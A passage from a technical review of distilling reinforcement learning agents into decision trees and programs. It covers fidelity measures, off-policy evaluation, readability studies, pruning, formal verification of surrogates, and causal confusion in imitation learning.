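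Bastani and colleagues state that their goal with VIPER is "to learn the best policy in a given class", and they wanted trees because trees are easy to verify. Someone who plans to run the tree in place of the network, with a proof that it is safe, has good reason to prioritize reward. The criticism applies to people who use VIPER's trees as explanations without checking how often the trees' actions match the agent's.

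Disagreeing with the agent also never lowers VIPER's training loss, even when the tree's action is better. The weights only determine which disagreements the tree avoids first. FIPE's total, by contrast, includes the surrogate's own return. If $\eta$ is small, a candidate that earns a higher return than the agent by acting differently can score better than a closer copy, which is the fault FIPE was meant to correct.

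### Stability and size

Two controllers can earn the same return and still handle a machine very differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* therefore supplements the usual measures of return, squared error and $R^2$ with two from control engineering. These are the largest angle the pole reaches once the system has settled, and chattering, the rate at which the controller reverses the force. The surrogate tree's chattering didn't lower its return, but it could wear out a real motor.

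The study also reports the tree's depth and number of leaves. The depth limit was 7, so the tree has at most $2^7 = 128$ leaves and can apply at most 128 different forces. The number of leaves measures both how long the explanation is and how coarsely the surrogate approximates a continuous action.

The study reports that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, but an episode ends if the pole passes 0.209 radians. An episode with swings that large could not have lasted 1,000 steps, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The study also calls these results a mathematical proof that the pole's movement stays within bounds, but 50 simulated episodes can't prove that.

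Bastani and colleagues first extracted a pole-balancing tree that earned the maximum reward, but neither it nor the original network was stable in the strict sense, which requires the pole to return to upright and settle there. To get a tree they could prove stable, they extracted a three-node tree from a different controller designed for stability. They then used a close approximation of the physics to calculate a region around the upright position from which the pole always returns.

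### A sound test

The analyst should split the log into training and test sets by episode, not by row. Codevilla and colleagues recorded ten frames per second, and successive frames of a drive are nearly identical. If the analyst splits rows at random, most test frames have a near-duplicate in the training set from a tenth of a second earlier, so a surrogate that just looked up the most similar training frame would score very well. If the analyst uses some episodes to choose the size of the tree, the final test needs a third set of episodes.

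A deterministic agent in a game without chance events plays the same episode every time it starts from the same position, so the test episodes need different starting positions.

The next step is to find out how often a constant rule would be right. Let $F_0$ be the share of test states in which the agent takes its commonest action. The share of the possible improvement that the surrogate achieves is

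$$\frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

If the MsPacman agent took one action in 80% of states, a surrogate with 82.9% agreement would achieve only 14.5% of the possible improvement over a constant rule that always chooses that action. When the logs contain a single action, as some *ReShap* logs do, every surrogate agrees completely, so the test is uninformative. In smooth control tasks, repeating the previous action is often a harder baseline to beat than the constant rule.

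Overall agreement can be high even when a surrogate is often wrong about rare actions. Codevilla and colleagues also examined networks trained to predict what human drivers did in dashboard videos. The simplest network was right in 78.0% of cases overall, 90.0% when the driver went straight and 32.4% in turns. The figures for the best network were 83.3%, 90.4% and 50.7%. The networks differ by 18 percentage points in turns but only about 5 overall, so the overall figures understate the difference in turns. For each action, the analyst should report how often the surrogate chooses it when the agent does, and how often the agent chooses it when the surrogate does.

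Uncertainty also depends on the number of episodes. Suppose a test has 50 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and the average agreement is 90%. Treating the 50,000 rows as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If agreement typically varies by 10 points between episodes, the real margin is nearly 3 points.

The analyst can also test whether the same agent would produce the same surrogate again. To do this, the analyst draws episodes at random from the training log, with repeats allowed, until the new log is as long as the old one, then fits a new tree and repeats the process perhaps 100 times. A split that appears in 95 of the trees is probably not an accident of the data, while one that appears in 20 may be. If the trees have different rules but choose the same actions, their predictions are more reliable than any one set of rules.

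Such instability can be severe. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used hospital records to learn treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, then repeated the whole procedure with different random starting points for the clustering. On average, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the first, out of 25 possible treatments, in only 26% of cases. A surrogate built on automatically generated features faces the same risk, although this study learned new policies rather than surrogates of an agent.

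### When the surrogate can't be run

The log contains the agent's return, but the analyst can't measure the surrogate's return directly when there is no simulator or a trial would be dangerous. The analyst can instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's return from data that another policy produced.

The basic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to the logged episodes that the surrogate would have been more likely to produce:

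$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and the product runs over its steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the analyst can estimate the agent's probabilities from the data if the log doesn't contain them.

For example, an agent might go left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. Going right gives a return of 10 in 90% of cases and 0 otherwise. The surrogate always goes right. In 100 of the agent's episodes, the 80 that go left get a weight of 0 and the 20 that go right get a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$. About 18 of these 20 have a return of 10, so the estimate of the surrogate's average return is $5 \times 180 / 100 = 9$, which is correct.

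This works poorly over many steps. A deterministic surrogate gives a probability of zero to every action but one, so, as Gottesman and colleagues point out, a single mismatch removes the whole episode. If the surrogate matches the logged action 95% of the time, independently at each step, the share of 100-step episodes that remain usable is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$$

If a surrogate agrees with the agent on 95% of steps and mismatches are independent, it matches every action in only about six of every thousand 100-step episodes. With 99% agreement, it does so in 37% of episodes. Real mismatches tend to cluster, so the share may be higher. But if the agent is stochastic, even a surrogate that always picks the agent's most probable action has mismatches. When that action has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the surrogate matches every action in only about one 100-step episode in 38,000.

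A deterministic agent causes a different problem, because the only usable episodes are those in which the surrogate would have acted as the agent did. The log contains no information about what happens when they differ. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing estimators for systems that rank items, such as search results, fail badly when the logging policy is deterministic because they rely on randomness in the logged choices.

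To see how much data an estimate really rests on, analysts calculate the effective sample size. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends it as a routine check:

$$n_e = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the junction example, the effective sample size is $100^2/500 = 20$, the number of rightward episodes. It can be very small in medical studies. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates a new treatment policy for stroke, it was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.2%, far below the 10% that the study cites as a common minimum. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report 1.9 out of 500. A surrogate should differ less from its agent than these policies differed from the doctors, but long episodes can still make the effective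 sample size small.

Per-decision importance sampling uses more of the data by weighting each reward only by the actions up to that point. With 95% agreement, 60% of episodes contribute to the estimate of the reward at step 10, and 8% at step 50. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias.

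Gottesman and colleagues tried these variants on the sepsis records, where survival earned 100 points and death lost 100. The estimates without this division spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the range of possible values. They also fitted a model of how patients' conditions change and used it to estimate the policy's value. That estimate varied little but was implausibly high, at about 70 compared with about 30 for the doctors. To reach 70, every patient would have to survive and the average stay would have to be less than half as long.

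Fitted Q evaluation avoids discarding episodes. It learns the surrogate's action-values from single steps, by repeatedly setting the value of each logged action to its reward plus the discounted value of the surrogate's action in the next state. But if the surrogate would reach states missing from the log, the method has to extrapolate their values. In an experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it failed to rank a set of policies usefully when the log came from a single policy, even one that sometimes tried every action (the correlations with the true ranking were −0.04 and −0.33). Logs from several policies covered the states better.

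For a deterministic agent, a simpler and perhaps more useful measure is the share of held-out episodes in which the surrogate matches the agent at every step. If this share is 90%, the gap between their average returns is at most about 10% of the range of possible returns, apart from sampling error. If it is 0.6%, the analyst can learn almost nothing from the log about how the surrogate would perform.

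## Whether people can read the surrogate

A surrogate that closely matches the agent still explains nothing if nobody can follow it. Decision trees are not always readable, because they can have anywhere from two leaves to several thousand.

### Working out one action, or reading everything

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton uses the word simulatability for how easily a person can do a model's work by hand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* builds on this idea and separates how hard it is to work out the action for a single state from how hard it is to read the whole model.

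Two models can rank in opposite orders under the two senses. Two possible surrogates for the lunar lander, which has eight features and four actions, show how. A full tree ten levels deep has 1,023 tests, so it is harder to read in full than a linear policy, which has four formulas with nine numbers each and fits on four lines. But the tree is easier to use, because a reader who wants one action makes only ten comparisons. With the linear policy, the reader has to do 32 multiplications, add up the results and pick the largest of four totals.

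Shape matters as well as size. A tree with 64 leaves always has 63 tests. If it is balanced, every decision takes six of them, but if it is completely lopsided, some decisions take all 63. The average number of tests per decision is

$$\bar{d} = \sum_{\ell} v_\ell\, d_\ell$$

where $v_\ell$ is the share of states that end in leaf $\ell$ and $d_\ell$ is the number of tests on the way there. Suppose an agent spends 90% of its time in a leaf two tests down and the rest in leaves twelve tests down. The average is only 3, but a reader has to make twelve comparisons in the unusual states, which may be the ones that most need explaining.

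Someone can manage both kinds of reading and still miss the point. The same study prints a linear surrogate for Mountain Car, with position $x$ and velocity $v$:

| Action | Total |
|---|---|
| Push left | $0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$ |
| Don't push | $-0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630$ |
| Push right | $-0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$ |

At position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, a car rolling left at 0.02 gets totals of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Rolling right at the same speed, it gets −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. The reader can see the strategy only by subtracting the first formula from the third, a step that neither sense of simulatability includes. The subtraction shows that pushing right beats pushing left when $v$ is above $0.044x + 0.013$. This threshold is close to zero near the bottom of the valley, so the car pushes the way it is already moving and gains height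 with each swing.

### Forty thousand policies

The experimenters wanted to compare the readability of many surrogates without asking people. They took trained agents from a public collection and copied them on eight control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games, with the positions of objects as inputs for the games. Their surrogates came from 15 model classes:

- linear policies
- ordinary trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
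- oblique trees in the same five sizes
- small neural networks in four sizes

Repeated runs with different copying methods and amounts of data gave about 40,000 policies, of which 35,000 were for the control tasks and only about 400 for Atari.

The experimenters measured how long a computer took to work out one action as a stand-in for the first sense of simulatability, and the size of the program in bytes as a stand-in for the second. Before measuring, they "unfolded" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python code with each operation written out in order.

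Without unfolding, the measurements depend more on the software than on the policy. In earlier work on INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues found that trees with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per action as Python programs and 236 microseconds in a standard machine-learning library, though a tree is equally easy to read in either form. In the larger study, policies of the same class also had nearly the same scores before unfolding, even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

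Behavioural cloning produced surrogates that performed worse than DAgger's on the control tasks and the robots. The experimenters did not try cloning on Atari. On the control tasks, the surrogates almost always matched the agents' rewards, but on the robots and the Atari games they fell short on average, even with the best copying method. Neural networks tended to earn the highest rewards on the control tasks, and trees on Atari.

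The readability ranking depended on the measure. Trees ran faster than neural networks, but a network could be a shorter program than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

To compare readability with reward, the experimenters kept the best policy of each class for each task and ran it for 100 new episodes. No class gave the best compromise on every task. On the lunar lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network gave the best compromise. On Pong, a tree gave the best compromise, and only fairly simple policies won the game at all. The experimenters point out that simple models can generalise better because they have less room to fit chance patterns in their data.

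None of the surrogates solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 dimensions, compared with 20 for Pong. This is limited evidence against readable policies for large problems, because the experimenters only tried trees of up to 128 nodes, in five runs with each of two copying methods. Many of the dimensions may also be irrelevant. In the INTERPRETER experiments, Kohler and colleagues cut Seaquest's features from 172 to 54 just by removing those that never change.

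The experimenters also trained a model to predict the readability scores from facts about each task. The number of state dimensions accounted for 81% of the model's feature importance when it predicted computing time, and 36% when it predicted program size. With only 16 tasks, these figures are rough at best.

### Do the measurements capture understanding?

The main argument for these measurements is that they broadly agree with studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The experimenters also compared the measurements with the time a program needs to prove facts about a policy, such as that a lander close to the ground never fires its engine downwards. They generated 500 random questions like this for each task and found that the simpler neural networks were much faster to check. But this compares one computer measurement with another,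 so it provides little evidence of how well people understand the policies.

Computing time understates how hard formulas are for people to use. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as quickly as it compares two numbers, while a person takes much longer to multiply than to compare. Program size can also mislead, because renaming a variable from "s[3]" to "ball_height" makes a program longer but easier to read.

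*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* counts leaves instead, which avoids the problem with names. But it acknowledges that people may find a larger tree with clearer features more readable than a smaller one.

Most of the earlier studies of people also dealt with classification models, not agents. They support a broad ranking of trees above equations, but they don't show that a difference of 20 microseconds or 500 bytes between two trees matters to a reader. Someone following an agent may have to apply the model hundreds of times in one episode, which makes a small difficulty in each decision more tiring.

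### Two studies with people

*ReShap* tested a surrogate tree for MsPacman on 50 participants. In each of four questions, participants received the feature values for one state and had to trace the tree to an action. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 ("I would not rely on this model's decisions at all") to 5 (full reliance). Qian and Zhao had used the same design a year earlier with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Both papers conclude that their surrogates preserve people's comprehension and trust, but the design can't support such a broad conclusion.

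One problem is that nobody knows what the features represent. *ReShap* uses a neural network to compress each screen into 16 numbers. One path through its tree leads to action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can follow these comparisons but can't tell from them whether the agent is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. *ReShap* also used a language model to put the path into words, but the model could only restate the comparisons.

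The lunar lander tree in the same paper is just as easy to trace and much more informative. On one path, the craft fires its main engine because its vertical velocity is at most −0.05, its rate of rotation is at most 0.02 and its vertical velocity is at most −0.1. The first test is redundant because the third is stricter. A reader can see that the craft is falling and that the engine will slow it down. A reader could also object if the rule made no sense, which is impossible with feature 13. Testing people on both trees would have shown how much named features help, but the study used only MsPacman.

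It is also unclear which tree the participants saw. The tree printed in *ReShap* tests feature 13 first, but the four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The questions fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, which tests feature 12 first. In the second question, for example, feature 12 is 6,892.5 (below that tree's threshold of 14,173.3), feature 4 is 765.0 (below 2,304.7) and feature 2 is 6,187.5 (below 6,694.6), so the answer is action 7. The results therefore probably describe the older surrogate, which was trained on 36 examples, and not the one whose fidelity and reward *ReShap* reports.

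Even without this mix-up, the printed trees would differ from the scored ones, because they stop at three levels to stay legible, while the fidelity and reward figures come from the full trees. A fair test of readability would use the full trees or report the fidelity of the short ones.

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods. The participants rated how well they could tell which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it chose the right actions for the right reasons. INTERPRETER's policies, written as short Python programs, got the highest ratings on all three. Unlike the MsPacman studies, this one compares several kinds of model. But it measured opinions, and people who feel they understand a program may still predict its actions wrongly. The participants were also accustomed to reading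 code, and Kohler and colleagues recommend further tests with people outside machine learning.

### Correct predictions and trust

The MsPacman studies counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree. But someone who uses a surrogate to understand an agent wants to predict the agent, so the surrogate's mistakes matter as much as the reader's.

Suppose a large tree agrees with the agent in 85% of states, but people trace it correctly only 80% of the time. A smaller tree agrees with the agent in 78% of states, and people trace it correctly 98% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent and never cancel out, people predict the agent correctly in

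$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 68\%$$

of states with the large tree and $0.78 \times 0.98 \approx 76\%$ with the small one. The less faithful surrogate then gives people the more accurate picture of the agent. Measuring this directly would be easy, since the researchers already have the agent's action for each state they show.

Trust is separate from readability. Tracing a tree four times shows participants that it is easy to follow, but not how often it matches the agent, so a high trust rating afterward may mean only that the task was easy. *ReShap* also describes a task in which people watch clips of the agent and the surrogate playing and rate their trust in each. The clips give them some evidence of how well each one plays, but not of how often the two choose the same action.

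People should trust a faithful surrogate more than an unfaithful one, so high trust isn't a good result in itself. To test whether trust depends on faithfulness, researchers could give two groups trees of the same length, one matching the agent in 95% of states and the other in 60%, and let both groups compare their tree's actions with the agent's. If both groups reported the same trust, the second would be relying too much on a poor description.

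### Limiting the number of leaves

The simplest way to get a short surrogate is to set a maximum number of leaves before training. Kohler and colleagues found that oblique trees with only 16 nodes could get more reward than the original agents on classic control tasks and on three Atari games, Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Larger trees generally did better, but even 64 nodes were too few for some tasks, including Tennis and two tasks with walking and hopping robots.

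VIPER's weighting had produced much smaller trees for Pong than DAgger, but Kohler and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage on the standard Atari version, where trees of the same size played about equally well with either method. Their possible explanations are that their agent may not have supplied good action-values, that their trees could compare two features in one test, and that they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. An analyst therefore can't count on weighting to make a tree smaller.

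### Pruning a finished tree

Pruning starts with a large tree and removes parts of it, sometimes without changing any of the tree's actions. For example, CART sometimes splits a group into two leaves with the same most common action, as in the toy car's log. Merging those leaves removes a test, and the tree still chooses the same action in every state.

Other cuts do change the surrogate. The pruning study, by Ringer and Tokic, compares three methods on trees of up to 1,024 leaves. One cuts off everything below a chosen depth. Another turns a node into a leaf once its rows nearly all have the same action. The third, called Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), uses the tree's behaviour:

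1. Run the tree in the environment and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes and merge any redundant leaves.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward.
4. If the reward is too low, undo the cut and try each half of the batch separately.
5. Repeat until no further cut keeps the reward high enough.

The lowest acceptable reward at step $i$ is

$$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big)$$

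where $R_{i-1}$ is the previous tree's reward, $\Delta$ is the largest drop allowed in one step and $\Phi$ is a floor for the whole process. $\Gamma$ is the unpruned tree's reward minus $\Delta$.

Suppose the unpruned tree earns 200, with $\Delta = 10$ and $\Phi = 140$. If the previous tree earned 185, the next one must earn at least 175. If it earned 230, perhaps by luck, the next one needs only 190, because $\Gamma$ prevents one high score from blocking later cuts. Small losses can still add up until the reward falls to 140.

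DACP kept more reward than the other two methods on most tasks. On CartPole, it cut the tree from eight leaves to six in its last step without losing performance. On most tasks the reward fell slowly at first and then sharply once the tree became too small. The results for a lunar lander with continuous controls were less regular. These are some of the steps:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the agent's reward |
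|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 90% |
| 654 | 219 | 83% |
| 126 | 164 | 62% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves earned more reward than the tree with 126. Pruning may have removed some bad rules, but chance could also explain the difference, since the reported spread around the average was about 150 points for the larger tree and 91 for the smaller. The analyst should therefore retest the chosen tree on new episodes.

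The study measures only how pruning affects reward, but a surrogate must also keep resembling the agent. Visit counts can put a limit on how much agreement pruning loses. If the removed branches decide the action in 2% of the held-out logged states, pruning can change the surrogate's action only in those states, so agreement can fall by at most two percentage points. Similarly, with the second method, if 95% of the rows at a node have the same action, turning the node into a leaf loses agreement on at most 5% of those rows.

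An analyst with only a log can therefore prune the tree by passing the logged states through it, counting how often each branch is visited, and replacing DACP's reward check with a limit on how much agreement with the agent can be lost. But the least visited branches may describe what the agent does in emergencies. Reporting which actions each cut removes, and in which states, would show readers what the shorter tree leaves out.

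### Programs that people can edit

INTERPRETER turns its finished tree into a Python program made of if-else statements. People can then change the policy by editing a line, which tests their understanding more than tracing a path through the tree does.

In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for picking them up, and the agent did not bring them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the start of a 32-node program that makes the submarine go up once it has a diver. The edited program rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the original agent.

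One of the six tests in the Pong program used the height of the opponent's paddle, which almost always matches the height of the ball. In a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, relying on the paddle is a mistake. Kohler and colleagues replaced the paddle's height with the ball's, and the program then played well in both versions.

The programs were clear enough for experts to repair, but these experts had designed the method and already knew about both faults from earlier work. The edits therefore don't show that a newcomer could find such faults by reading the programs. An edited program is also a new policy and no longer describes the original agent.

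A short and accurate program can still make the rule it copies hard to see. Kohler and colleagues also applied INTERPRETER to a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The resulting program matched the expert's amount every time with only a handful of tests, and an agricultural expert agreed that it used sensible features. But every test subtracts something from the nitrogen level, and one checks whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. Few readers would guess from this that the expert followed a fixed schedule. If the analyst had allowed only tests on single features, the schedule might have been easier to see.

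### Trees for the next few steps

A reader who wants to know what the agent is about to do can read a local tree instead of the whole policy. This tree covers only the states the agent could reach within a chosen number of steps.

One way to get a local tree is to prune the full surrogate. When a lunar lander is high above the ground, neither leg can touch down in the next few steps, so every test on leg contact has a known answer and can be removed. If only five of the tree's 64 leaves are reachable, four tests are enough to separate them. The short tree chooses the same actions as the full one in all the states it covers, so it loses no fidelity there.

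Another way is to fit a new tree to logged states from similar moments. A small tree can then describe details that a global tree of the same size would have to omit. But the log may contain few similar moments, and the tree may fit chance patterns in them. The analyst also has to determine which states are reachable, either from the log, which may miss some, or from a simulator.

INTERPRETER's results on Tennis suggest that dividing up a policy can help. Kohler and colleagues trained one 32-node program for when the player is above the net and another for below it. Together they played better than a single program with 32 or 64 nodes, and a reader has to follow only one at a time. Each program covers a region of the court rather than the next few steps, but the idea of explaining one part of the policy at a time is the same.

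Local trees make single actions easier to work out but the whole policy harder to read. If each tree covers 20 steps, a 1,000-step episode takes 50 trees. With three leaves each, they have 150 leaves in total, more than twice as many as the 64-leaf tree. Neighbouring trees fitted separately may also give different actions for the same state, and the reader then can't tell from the trees which action the agent would take.

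## What the surrogate shows about the original agent

People who use a surrogate to understand an agent usually reason as follows:

1. The surrogate agrees with the agent in the tested states.
2. The surrogate has a certain property.
3. Therefore the agent has that property too.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* distils an agent into a decision tree and uses the tree to explain the agent's behaviour. A surrogate can be good evidence of how an agent usually behaves, but poor evidence of what it does in emergencies, whether it is safe, or why it acts as it does.

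### Usual behaviour and rare states

Claims about the surrogate's average behavior also hold for the agent, within a known margin of error. If a surrogate brakes in 30% of the test states and agrees with the agent in 95% of them, the agent must brake in between 25% and 35% of those states. The analyst hardly needs the surrogate for this, since the log contains the agent's own actions. The surrogate is more useful for finding patterns to check. In Bewley and Lawry's tree, for example, the lunar lander appeared to earn less when it came in from the right, and anyone with the log can check that by averaging the returns.

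The margin widens quickly for smaller groups of states. If the overall agreement is $F$ and a group makes up a share $q$ of the test states, then

$$\text{disagreement within the group} \le \frac{1 - F}{q}$$

A surrogate that agrees with the agent in 98% of states can be wrong in at most 10% of a group that makes up a fifth of the states, but in all of a group that makes up a fiftieth. A claim about emergencies therefore requires measuring agreement in emergencies alone, and a log may contain only a few. If the surrogate agrees with the agent in all of ten independent emergencies, the disagreement rate in emergencies could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

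### Proofs about the tree

A claim that an agent is safe covers every state that can occur, including those nobody has tested. Decision trees are useful for verifying such a claim because a program can check all their rules at once, which is why Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER to produce them.

In a simplified game of Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the paddle misses the ball at the bottom of the screen. The goal was to prove that a ball starting in the upper half with at least a minimum vertical speed always returns to the upper half within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again, so the player never loses. The ball's motion and the surrogate tree both follow linear rules within separate regions, so the Z3 solver can search the whole continuous range of starting positions for a violation.

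Z3 found a position near the edge of the screen from which the 31-node tree may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues repaired the system by adding a rule at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region, or by making the paddle slightly longer. After either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

None of this settled whether the original network was safe. The network did not lose from the position that defeated the tree, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not know whether it would lose from another. The proof for the repaired tree doesn't cover the network. A failure of the tree is easier to check on the network than a proof is, because it takes only one run from the same position, while no number of runs can prove that the network never fails.

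The other proofs are narrower. Z3 proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole up on a cart that moves to the right, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode and with a linear approximation of the physics. The stability proof is for the tree copied from a different controller, and it covers only starting states in which every variable is within 0.03 of its value when the pole is upright and everything is at rest.

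In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game's physics, so they checked only whether small changes to the state would change the tree's action. Checking each of five random states took under three seconds. For comparison, they ran Reluplex, a tool that checks neural networks, on a separate network trained on the tree's seven features, because the original network reads images. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The comparison shows that trees are much quicker to check, but it doesn't show how robust the original network is.

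### Checking a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal tried to close this gap in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Their neural policies control five simulated drones that exchange messages and have 200 steps to capture three targets on a grid. They trained a decision tree for each drone on 100,000 state-action pairs. Trees with about 1,800 internal nodes matched the neural policies' actions on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out pairs, and trees with about 4,200 matched them on 98.3%.

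They then translated the smaller trees into a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state, for a program called PRISM. The chain only approximates the trees. In each leaf, the drone sometimes takes a random action instead of the one the leaf specifies, to allow for the tree's errors. PRISM also can't handle five drones at once, so Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones in pairs, used statistics from simulations to represent the others, and added up the collision probabilities of all ten pairs.

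The chain met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. To find out whether the results also held for the neural policies, they ran those policies for 10,000 episodes and published this comparison:

| Event | Requirement | Chain built from the trees | Neural policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe distance throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
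| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The neural policies did slightly better than the chain on every row. By the paper's own figures, all three safety differences fall outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper says they are within them. The differences for collisions and boundary crossings are slightly larger than the margin of error, and the one for safe distance is about twice as large. This matters little, because the chain understates how safe the policies are. It matters more that the comparison leaves out two of the five safety requirements, those on deadlock and staying in contact.

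No guarantee reaches the neural policies. Farooq and Iqbal do give a general bound. If the trees disagree with the neural policies on a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, an episode has $H$ steps and the trees' probability of an accident is $\hat p$, then the neural policies' probability is at most

$$\hat p + H\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.021$ and $H = 200$, the second term is 4.2, and a limit above 1 doesn't constrain a probability. Disagreement would have to fall below 0.0035% of steps for the trees' 0.3% to support a guarantee of less than 1%. The real requirement is about five times stricter, because a disagreement by any of the five drones can change the outcome.

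Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is useless at this level of agreement and rely on the simulations instead. But the simulations ran the neural policies, so they would support the same conclusion without the trees. The simulations also cover only drones that start in random positions. The trees do give some insight into where the policies are hard to copy. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred in crowded areas and only 7% within two cells of another drone, which may be why the safety figures matched better than the others.

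### When a proof carries over

A proof about the surrogate also applies to the agent if the two choose the same action in every state the surrogate can reach from the permitted starting states, even if they differ in other states. They start in the same state, take the same action and, given the same chance events, reach the same next state, and this repeats until the episode ends. The corridor has only three cells, so three queries are enough to check whether a deterministic robot agrees with its surrogate.

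With continuous actions, a limit on how much the agent's actions differ from the surrogate's can be enough to extend a proof about the surrogate to the agent. Suppose a surrogate steers a car back by half its distance from the lane's centre at every step, and a proof shows that the car stays within 0.7 metres of the centre. Suppose also that the agent's correction differs from the surrogate's by at most 0.1 metres whenever the car is within 0.9 metres of the centre. If the agent steers a second car from the same starting position, each step halves the existing gap between the two cars and adds at most 0.1 metres to it. The agent's car is therefore never more than $0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + \dots = 0.2$ metres from the surrogate's, and it stays within 0.9 metres of the centre.

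Establishing such a limit is the hard part, because the analyst has to check the agent throughout each region. For a neural network, this requires a tool like Reluplex and access to the network's weights. Someone who can only query the agent can sample the region, but 3,000 random queries without a disagreement show only, at 95% confidence, that the agent disagrees with the surrogate in at most 0.1% of the region, which could still include states that lead to an accident.

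Alternatively, the surrogate can run in the agent's place, as Bastani and colleagues intended. The proof then covers the controller in use, so the original agent's safety no longer matters. However, the surrogate may earn less reward than the agent, and the proof still depends on an accurate model of the physics and on whatever program turns camera images into the tree's features.

### Same actions, different reasons

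"Why did the agent brake?" can be a question about which inputs the action depends on or about the computation that produced it. An analyst can investigate the inputs by changing one at a time and querying the agent. Querying alone can't determine the computation, because two programs can give the same output for every input and work differently inside. A surrogate fitted to a log may be wrong even about which inputs matter, for three reasons.

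Features are often correlated, and when two nearly always have matching values in the log, a tree can split on either one and fit almost equally well. Dmitruka and Freivalds's power-grid tree, for example, relied mostly on different features than its agent did.

An agent may also remember things that the log leaves out. Suppose a delivery robot sees a sign at the start of a corridor that shows which way to turn at the far end. The robot drifts towards that side on the way, and the log records only its position. A tree will learn "turn left if you are on the left", which fits the log perfectly. If somebody pushed the robot to the other side, it would still follow the sign, and the tree would predict the wrong turn.

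The third problem is causal confusion, in which a model treats an effect of the agent's actions, or something that accompanies them, as their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose a log of 1,000 frames contains five stops of 20 frames each, and the light lags one frame behind the brake. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. A car that followed the rule would never brake, because the light would never come on. Someone who read only the rule would wrongly conclude that the driver brakes in response to the light.

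To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators on several control tasks and Atari games, with and without the expert's previous action as an extra input. All the imitators had almost no error on held-out data, but those with the extra input needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the other imitators but scored lower. De Haan and colleagues also cite results from a simulated driving task, where an imitator that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

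Other researchers have found the same problem in different forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that receive several past observations and learn to repeat the previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving models that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped. It notes that one earlier work attributes the problem to distribution shift instead of causal confusion, and that most remedies have worked only for the form they were designed for. It describes the problem as unsolved under either name.

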